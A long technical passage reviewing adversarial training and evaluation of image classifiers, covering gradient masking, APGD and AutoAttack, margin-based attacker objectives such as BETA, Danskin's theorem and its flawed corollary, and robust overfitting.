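Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient succeed more often than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 draws or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
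- A much larger ε doesn't make the attack much more successful.

Random noise is a weak attack, so if random sampling outperforms a gradient search by a clear margin, the gradient search has probably failed.

Adversarial training with PGD showed none of the five signs, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy. They warned, however, that the signs may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argued that it can't show whether a defence based on random noise gets its robustness mainly from masked gradients.

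### Adaptive steps and AutoAttack

Even with useful gradients, a fixed step size can keep PGD from reaching a higher loss. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the search, and the user sets only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ set, and adds momentum by mixing part of the previous move into each new one. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search therefore explores widely at first and then refines the best point it has found.

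Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on several networks, including the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. They added momentum to PGD and ran it for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes. At every step size, PGD's loss levelled off at a lower value than APGD's. APGD also uses only gradients, so PGD had stopped improving before it reached the best maxima available to a first-order attack. The flat loss curves in the landscape experiments were therefore partly a result of PGD's fixed step size.

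The difference in accuracy was usually small. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness with three different losses, and these are the average robust accuracies:

| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. On the models tested, better steps lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered it by more than 4. This suggests that the conjecture is roughly right for a given loss, but that cross-entropy is often a poor loss for the attack.

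One weakness of cross-entropy is that rounding can make its gradient zero. If the correct label's score is 110 higher than every other score, each wrong label has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. Dividing all scores by 10 changes no prediction but restores a usable gradient. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective. After they rescaled the scores, the same attack estimated robustness much more accurately.

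AutoAttack combines four attacks so that one may find an adversarial example that another misses. It runs APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a version of the DLR loss aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model's outputs and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and a version that takes slightly more compute did so in all but one. For 13 models, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported. Some of the researchers whose results were affected had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

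### Reading robustness from the search path

Researchers have also looked for signs of robustness in the path that PGD takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) compared 20-step paths for three networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each network, the study used 3,000 correctly classified test images. The loss again levelled off before the last step.

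Durgule concludes from the two adversarially trained networks that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust models from weak ones, but the comparison is flawed because it mixes attack sizes. The networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, under attacks at ε = 0.1, while their robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2% were measured at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 their robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar losses are expected.

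Early in the search at ε = 0.1, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, although the two networks had nearly equal accuracy at that ε. A search path that keeps changing direction therefore doesn't imply a weak model, at least for this one small architecture.

### When the highest loss is not an error

A deeper problem with cross-entropy as the attacker's objective is that PGD can increase it without causing a wrong prediction, which is what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces this to using the same loss for training and attack. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The trainer can force the error down by lowering this bound, but raising it doesn't guarantee the attacker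 a mistake.

Maximizing cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example, because a perturbation with a higher loss does not always cause an error. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction. A loss above log 10 (2.30) guarantees an error, because the correct label then has a probability below a tenth and some other label must have more. Between these values, the prediction can be correct or wrong. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, a second label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct and the loss is 2.21. If another perturbation gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.71, so maximizing the loss selects the first perturbation.

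Robey and colleagues also construct a case in which a perfect search fails. A linear classifier with three classes gives an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the correct label is the one with score −x₂, and the perturbation may have an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.8. The two candidates compare as follows:

| Perturbation | Scores | Probability of correct label | Loss | Prediction |
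|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.97 | Correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) maximizes cross-entropy over the set. It gives the correct label the lowest possible probability, but the remaining probability splits evenly between two wrong labels, so neither becomes more probable than the correct one. Even with unlimited steps and restarts, maximizing cross-entropy would not produce a misclassification here.

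If the true maximum of the cross-entropy is below log 2, no allowed perturbation causes an error. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that using cross-entropy voids all guarantees on robustness. Their argument applies only when the maximum is higher and there are at least three classes, in which case the loss alone can't show whether an adversarial example exists. With two classes, the model errs exactly when the correct label's probability falls below one half, so the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation does.

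### A separate objective for the attacker

The remedy is to give the attacker and the trainer different objectives. In game theory, a zero-sum game is one in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the version of Robey and colleagues the attacker maximizes a margin while the trainer minimizes cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. For each wrong label j, the margin is

M_j = (score of label j) − (score of the correct label).

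A positive M_j means that label j scores higher than the correct label. If the largest margin over all wrong labels and all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it gives an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. Maximizing the margin is therefore an exact test for adversarial examples, whereas cross-entropy gives only a bound. In the linear example, maximizing the margin selects (0.57, 0.57) or its mirror image, both of which fool the classifier.

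Best Targeted Attack (BETA) runs one gradient search for each wrong label and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. BETA adversarial training then updates the parameters using the cross-entropy at that perturbation. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per example, so ten-step BETA needs about 91 gradients per update, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD.

As an attack, BETA nearly matches AutoAttack with much less computation. Robey and colleagues ran 30 steps of BETA on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. It was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on average but slightly weaker on every model, leaving accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher. The targeted version of APGD, which also searches separately for each wrong label, matched or slightly beat BETA on every model, so most of the benefit seems to come from targeting the labels one at a time.

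The results for training are more mixed. The best epoch in this table is the one with the best accuracy on held-out images, and the last is the end of training:

| Training | Clean, best epoch | 40-step PGD, best / last | APGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% / 39.5% | 44.4% / 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% / 45.0% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

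With ten steps and at the best epoch, BETA training produces a network no more robust than PGD training does. Its advantage is that robustness hardly declines by the last epoch, while the PGD-trained network loses several points to robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. The results are consistent with that, but they come from one architecture and one dataset, and BETA training also used far more computation. The reported accuracy is also higher under APGD (42.6%) than under 40-step PGD (39.5%), although APGD should be the stronger attack, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 39.5%.

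Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, identified the same mismatch and found that it had little effect on training. Their attacker maximizes a reflected loss, −log(1 + e^z), where z is positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one. This loss is a lower bound on the error, while two-class cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−z)), is an upper bound. With more than two classes, the attacker targets the most likely wrong label. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with a 16-step search and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Robust accuracy was 48.9% with cross-entropy and 48.8% with the reflected loss. Targeting only the most likely wrong label can miss errors that a search over all labels would find, so the experiment does not directly test BETA.

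In two-class problems, both losses rise as z falls and therefore have the same maxima, but their gradients differ in size. On a confidently correct example, the gradient with respect to z is close to 0 for cross-entropy and close to −1 for the reflected loss. Mianjy and Arora observed the effect of this difference on a network trained in the ordinary way to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. An ℓ2 PGD attack found errors for 0.3% of test digits when it used cross-entropy and 25.6% when it used the reflected loss. Attacks with sign steps, which discard the size of the gradient, gave identical results for both losses.

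The choice of attack mattered less for training than for testing. A network trained against the weak ℓ2 attack on cross-entropy had an error rate of only 3.4% under the stronger reflected attack. A search that misses many adversarial examples at test time can therefore still produce useful training examples, though it is a poor way to measure robustness.

### When the search provably comes close

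Local maxima remain even with an exact objective. The guarantee for the margin applies to its true maximum, which BETA searches for using the same kind of gradient search as PGD. Proving that the search succeeds requires assumptions about the network.

Mianjy and Arora give such a proof for networks with two layers, two classes and an ℓ2 perturbation set. The hidden units use the leaky ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed constant. The attack must use the reflected loss and a sufficiently small step size α. Let P* be the probability of the wrong label at the best allowed perturbation, and P its probability at the perturbation that PGD returns after K steps. Then

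P* ≤ 2P + 4ε²/(αK).

The last term shrinks as the number of steps grows, so with enough steps PGD reaches at least about half of the best possible wrong-label probability. But if the best perturbation gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9, the theorem guarantees only 0.45, and the prediction could still be correct.

The theorem also requires that some allowed perturbation fools the network by a minimum margin. This margin grows with ε and with the difference between the leaky ReLU's two slopes, and it falls to zero when the slopes are equal, which makes the network linear. Mianjy and Arora could not remove the requirement for nonlinear networks. A gradient search only gets close to the best perturbation in a finite number of steps, so if that perturbation barely fools the network, the number of steps needed to find an error can grow without limit.

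## Updating the model on the examples found

Once the search has found damaging perturbations, adversarial training updates the model on the perturbed inputs as if they were ordinary training data, so that the perturbations do less damage.

### One training step

Let η be the learning rate, the number that scales each step on the parameters. One update on a batch of m examples runs as follows:

1. Keep θ fixed and run PGD on each input xᵢ to get a perturbation δᵢ.
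2. Treat every δᵢ as a constant from here on.
3. Compute the gradient of the average of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) with respect to θ.
4. Subtract η times this gradient from θ.

The next update needs new searches, because the old perturbations suited the old θ.

In logistic regression, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so one can check the update by hand. With weights w = (2, −1), no constant term, and an input x = (0.5, 0.2) with label 1, the weighted sum is 0.8. For ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation moves each input value against the sign of its weight, so δ = (−0.1, 0.1). The perturbed input is (0.4, 0.3), which lowers the sum to 0.5 and gives a loss of 0.474. With δ fixed, the gradient with respect to w is −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3), or (−0.151, −0.113). A step with η = 1 changes the weights to (2.151, −0.887) and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.439.

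Item 2 gives the correct gradient here, even though it ignores how the worst δ depends on w. Differentiating the exact worst-case loss, log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x)), which accounts for that dependence, gives the same result, (−0.151, −0.113).

### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, explains the agreement. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S, and δ*(θ) for the set of perturbations that attain it. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that L has a gradient in θ for every δ, and that this gradient changes continuously with θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

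φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in δ*(θ) of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y).

If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, φ is differentiable, with gradient ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y). A small change in θ affects the maximum directly and also moves the perturbation that attains it. The second effect vanishes to first order because the loss is flat in δ at a maximum inside S, and a maximum at a corner of S usually stays there.

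Mądry and colleagues claimed as a corollary that, for any perturbation that attains the maximum, a small training step against the gradient at that perturbation lowers φ, as long as the gradient isn't zero.

There are two gaps between the theorem and practice, both of which Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. The first comes from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. Both make the gradient jump at some values of θ, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. The second gap is that PGD finds local maxima. They answer that a local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region S′, so the theorem applies to an adversary confined to S′. The update should then reduce the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but the argument doesn't cover perturbations outside S′, where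 the loss may already be higher and may increase after the update.

A bad local maximum can also stop training, as Liang and colleagues show with a one-dimensional ReLU example. A similar example is the loss max(0, θδ), with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the loss is highest at δ = 1, where its derivative with respect to θ is 1. For every negative δ, the loss is flat at zero, so a search that starts there doesn't move. The derivative with respect to θ is also zero there, so the model doesn't change.

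### Why the corollary fails

The corollary is false even when the search finds an optimal adversarial example. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at such an example raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

The error is in the last line of the proof. Mądry and colleagues take h to be the gradient at one maximizer and correctly show that φ rises along h. They then conclude that φ falls along −h. This holds for a differentiable function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink. For example, |t| is the maximum of t and −t, and it rises in both directions from t = 0.

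Suppose two perturbations, A and B, attain the same maximum loss, and the parameter gradients at them are a = (1, 0) and b = (−2, 1). Danskin's formula gives the rate at which each loss changes along a given step:

| Step along | Loss at A | Loss at B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −a | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −b | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| −(0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A step against either gradient alone raises the maximum at rate 2, because the inner product of a and b is −2. The vector (0.1, 0.3) is 0.7a + 0.3b, the shortest weighted average of a and b with non-negative weights. A step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. In general, the direction of steepest descent is opposite to the shortest such average of the gradients at all the maximizers. If that average is zero, no direction lowers the maximum to first order.

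Latorre and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It collects a finite number of adversarial examples, computes the parameter gradient at each, and solves a small optimization problem to find the weights for averaging the gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the result as an approximation to the steepest direction over the full, possibly infinite, set of maximizers. The method needs several adversarial examples and parameter gradients, while ordinary adversarial training needs one of each.

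On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD training in the early stages, and DDi was more stable. The networks in this experiment used smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a common component that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over the batch. PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

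### How much the counterexample matters

Exact ties between maximizers are rare, but near ties cause the same trouble for steps of realistic size. Suppose the loss is 1.00 at A and 0.99 at B, with the gradients above. A is then the only maximizer, so −a is a descent direction. But a step of η = 0.01 lowers the loss at A to 0.99 and raises the loss at B to 1.01, so the maximum goes up. Only steps below 0.005 lower it. Since PGD finds many separate maxima with similar losses around one image, near ties are probably common in deep networks, though the similar losses don't show how often the gradients conflict.

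A series of steps can lower the maximum loss even if some of the steps raise it. Suppose the losses at A and B start equal and change linearly with θ, and each step descends the gradient of the higher loss (A's if they tie) with step size η = 0.01. The first step raises the maximum by 0.02, but after ten steps, seven for A and three for B, both losses are 0.01 below where they started. The proportions 0.7 and 0.3 are the weights that give the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, so these ten steps move θ exactly as far as ten DDi steps would.

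This behaviour is general for convex losses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of φ. A subgradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches φ at θ and nowhere lies above it. A single subgradient step may raise the loss, but many steps with a suitably shrinking learning rate approach the minimum. Deep networks aren't convex, so they have no such guarantee. The same mechanism may still partly explain why PGD training works despite the false corollary, because each pass over the data starts the search at a new random point and can find a different maximum.

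Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. These results support the method, though not the proof behind it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also uses the method but notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search.

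### When the two players take turns

Adversarial training resembles a game in which the adversary and the model take turns. If each move is the best response to the other player's last move, the game may never converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier with two classes.

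The classifier minimizes a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), plus a penalty on large weights. Each input feature has mean μ in class 1 and −μ in class −1, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if ε ≥ |μ|, because the adversary can then move the class means to or past zero.

If one such feature has μ = 0.1 and a positive weight, and ε = 0.2, the adversary subtracts 0.2 from the feature in class 1 and adds 0.2 in class −1, so the class means become −0.1 and 0.1. The best classifier for the perturbed data gives the feature a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the adversary reverses its perturbation, the means become 0.3 and −0.3, and the next classifier can't give the feature a negative weight. Balcan and colleagues show that with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge.

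The same game has a stable solution, called a saddle point or Nash equilibrium. In it, the adversary shifts the feature by only 0.1, which makes both class means zero, and the classifier gives the feature zero weight. The classifier can't use a feature with equal means, and the adversary gains nothing from changing a feature with zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that all equilibria have the same classifier, which ignores every non-robust feature.

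In adversarial training on 10,000 synthetic training examples, the weights kept fluctuating, and the final model had perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimizing the result directly made training steadier.

The proof assumes that the classifier moves all the way to its best response. Practical adversarial training takes one small step between searches, which changes the outcome in the example above. The update lowers the weight when it is positive and raises it when it is negative, so with small steps the weight stays close to zero, its equilibrium value. For a linear classifier, these updates are subgradient steps on a convex worst-case loss and converge if the learning rate shrinks suitably. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against the usual procedure than against training a model fully on a fixed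 set of adversarial examples before computing new ones.

### Differentiating through the attacker

A different response to an imperfect search is to train against the search itself. Let A(θ) be the perturbation that the attacker's algorithm returns for parameters θ. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, minimize L(θ, x + A(θ), y) in place of the true maximum. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

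(gradient in θ with δ fixed) + (derivative of A with respect to θ) × (gradient in δ).

Standard adversarial training holds δ fixed when it differentiates the loss with respect to θ, so it omits the term that comes from δ changing with θ. At an exact maximum inside S, the gradient in δ is zero, so this term is zero, as Danskin's theorem implies. If the search stops early, the term can be large. For example, the loss θδ − δ²/2 has its maximum, θ²/2, at δ = θ, and the derivative of that maximum is θ. An attacker who takes a single gradient step of size 0.5 from zero stops at δ = 0.5θ. Holding δ fixed there gives a derivative of 0.5θ, while differentiating through the step gives 0.75θ, which is the derivative of the loss this attacker reaches, 0.375θ².

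For smooth attackers, Fiez and colleagues prove that training makes almost steady progress on a smoothed version of this objective and can't get stuck in a cycle. Their worst-case bounds grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, but the gradients they measured on MNIST did not. They estimate that computing the gradient takes no more than about twice as much computation as evaluating the objective.

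PGD's output is not a smooth function of θ, because projection creates kinks. In the usual ℓ∞ version, each sign step also adds or subtracts a fixed amount α, so a very small change in θ normally flips no sign, and the search returns the same δ from the same starting point. The derivative of A with respect to θ is therefore zero almost everywhere, and differentiating through the search adds nothing to the gradient.

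Fiez and colleagues therefore used ten plain gradient steps without projection in their MNIST experiment. Over five runs, training with the full gradient made the model more robust than training with the first part alone, both against gradient ascent with various settings and against attacks using the Adam optimizer. Without projection, only the step size and the number of steps limit the perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the full gradient would help against an adversary with a fixed ε.

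### Capacity

Even correct updates can't produce a good solution if the network can't represent one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by varying the network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent. On MNIST, with an adversary at ε = 0.3, they started with a network that had 2 filters in its first convolutional layer, 4 in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three.

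The smallest networks reached good accuracy with ordinary training, but after PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image. This is a reasonable outcome given the loss function, because a network too small to resist the attack has a lower worst-case loss if it ignores the image. A model that gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1 regardless of the image has a loss of log 10, or 2.30, under any attack. A model that classifies clean digits well but lets the adversary reduce the correct label's probability to 0.01 has a worst-case loss of 4.6.

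Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why adversarial training needs more model capacity. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the ℓ∞ sets around them, which are squares in two dimensions. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary. In the researchers' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell as capacity grew.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. These are the test accuracies at ε = 8/255:

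| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under the 20-step attack by only 2.1 points. The extra width reduced the clean accuracy lost to PGD training much more than it improved robustness on new images.

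### Robust overfitting

Updating the model on adversarial examples can keep lowering its loss on those examples even as it becomes less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and named it robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then declined to 48.6%, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

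Ordinary training of deep networks rarely has this problem. Networks can fit their training images perfectly and still improve on test images, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found the decline on every dataset they tried. These are some of their results, with the final figure averaged over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
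|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The size of the decline depends on how large a perturbation the adversary can make. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* compares training on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits (ε) of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and finds much milder overfitting at 2/255.

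The learning rate affects when robust accuracy on test images starts to decline. Rice and colleagues got smoother curves with smoother schedules, but robust accuracy still declined, and its peak was lower than with one sudden reduction in the learning rate. Wider networks had better robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training, but accuracy still fell by a large amount between the two at every width. Further training after the peak reduced robust accuracy, even though added capacity, which also lets a network fit its training data more closely, improved it.

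### Early stopping and the record of progress

The simplest remedy is again early stopping. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose the epoch at which to stop. A smaller network had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set at the chosen epoch, compared with 53.3% at its best epoch.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES, a well-known alternative to PGD training, penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. Its developers had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the apparent substantial improvement over PGD training came from the choice of epoch. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack. Robey and colleagues cite robust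 overfitting as one sign that researchers had overestimated progress.

Standard remedies for overfitting did no better. Rice and colleagues tuned each one separately on the smaller network:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
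| Cutout (hides a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

For early stopping, the final figure is the accuracy at the epoch chosen on held-out images. Only adding extra data, 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, and only when the two were combined. The final figure for the extra-data run is low because robust accuracy varied by about four points either way between epochs. Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting in that run's curve.

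### Explanations

The success of extra data fits an older theoretical result. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarizes work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data. A network with too few examples can memorize how to resist attacks on each training image without learning anything that carries over to new ones. This explains a gap between training and test accuracy, but it doesn't by itself explain why test accuracy falls after peaking.

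Some researchers look for the cause of the decline in particular training examples. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) compares training against weak and strong adversaries, since only the strong ones produce the overfitting. It considers both the examples with large losses and those whose losses stay small despite the strong attack as possible causes. Its proposed method, MLCAT, is meant to eliminate the overfitting.

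Other work looks at the shape of the loss as a function of θ. At a sharp minimum of the training loss, small changes in θ raise the loss a lot, and the model may also generalize poorly to the test data. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies adversarial training to the parameters by perturbing θ to raise the loss, then training the model to keep the loss low at the perturbed θ too. Weight averaging also tends to find flatter regions. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists sharp loss surfaces and the memorization of non-robust examples as the main suspected causes in the literature, and describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial solutions.

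The optimizer may also contribute. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei and colleagues (2022) keep the search unchanged but replace the rule that updates θ. They prove that the convergence rate of their optimizer, ENGM, doesn't depend on the variance of the gradients. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, ENGM improved a wide range of adversarial training methods and reduced robust overfitting.

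### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have added explanations of the overfitting, but the field has not settled on one. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) analyses it through the features a network learns for each class, including features shared by several classes. *Does Order Matter* cites analyses of how complex a representation robust classification requires. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* argues that researchers have treated ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting too separately, and proposes one framework, DOM, for all three.

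*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier explanations for never attributing robust overfitting to the objective of adversarial training itself. It says that giving the attacker a separate margin objective, as BETA does, eliminates the overfitting. But this doesn't establish that the original objective was the cause, because AWP and extra data also reduce the overfitting without changing the attacker's objective.

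Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, note that larger networks are usually more robust but that extra parameters in the wrong layers can reduce robustness. They suspect that a network with all its parameters from the start may settle early on a poor way of fitting the adversarial examples. Their method starts with a smaller network and, during training, adds hidden channels to the layers with the highest usage scores. It also smooths the loss surface with techniques from AWP and a related method.

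On CIFAR-10, GRAPE reached 56.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.7% for ordinary adversarial training of ResNet-18, a standard residual network. GRAPE used nearly the same computation per image and 21% fewer parameters. A variant that grew into exactly the ResNet-18 architecture reached 56.5%, so the final architecture explains little of the gain. Both versions combine gradual growth with smoothing, so comparing them with plain adversarial training can't show how much each technique contributes. Accuracy under 20-step PGD is also weaker evidence of robustness than accuracy under AutoAttack.

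## The maximum, the average and the measures between them

In high dimensions, random perturbations almost never come close to the worst one, because most of their effects cancel. Take a score that sums the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. At ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation shifts this score by about 96.4. Uniform noise between −ε and ε shifts it with a standard deviation of about 1.0, so the worst shift is about 96 standard deviations from the mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the chance that noise produces at least half the worst shift is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

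Deep networks show a similar gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. These are the shares of correct predictions that survived, counting only images that the network classified correctly when unchanged:

| Limit ε | Uniform noise | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 6.3% |
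| 16/255 | 97.3% | 0.05% |

They also tested twelve networks on three datasets at ε = 16/255. Between 83% and 97% of correct predictions stayed correct under uniform noise, and at most 0.02% stayed correct under AutoAttack.

Early work treated adversarial robustness and robustness to random noise as separate quantities. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) measures the first by the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and gives robustness to uniform noise its own definition. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) connects them through p, the share of noisy copies of an input that keep the right label. An adversarial example exists if p is less than 1. But counting errors among random draws can't distinguish p = 1 from a value just below 1. If 1,000 draws all keep the label, up to about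 0.3% of the perturbations could still cause an error, at 95% confidence.

### Measures between the two extremes

For a fixed model and input, the loss L is a random number when δ is drawn from a base distribution μ over the perturbation set, usually the uniform distribution. The average and the maximum are two ways to summarize this loss, and several other measures lie between them.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the L^q norm of the loss,

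(E[L^q])^(1/q).

At q = 1, the q-norm of the loss over the perturbations δ is the average loss. Raising the loss to a high power makes the largest values dominate, so the norm approaches the maximum as q grows. This q is separate from the norm that limits the size of δ.

The soft maximum, also known as the log-sum-exp function, is

T · log E[exp(L/T)],

where the temperature T is a positive number. It approaches the average at high temperatures and the maximum at low ones.

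*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduces the ρ-essential supremum, the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. For example, if it is 2 at ρ = 1%, at least 99% of perturbations have a loss of 2 or less.

Suppose that 90% of a perturbation set has loss 0.1, another 9.9% has loss 2, and the remaining 0.1% has loss 5. The last column below shows what happens if the loss in the rare region is 10 instead:

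| Measure | Rare loss 5 | Rare loss 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.293 | 0.298 |
| L^q norm, q = 10 | 2.51 | 5.01 |
| L^q norm, q = 100 | 4.67 | 9.33 |
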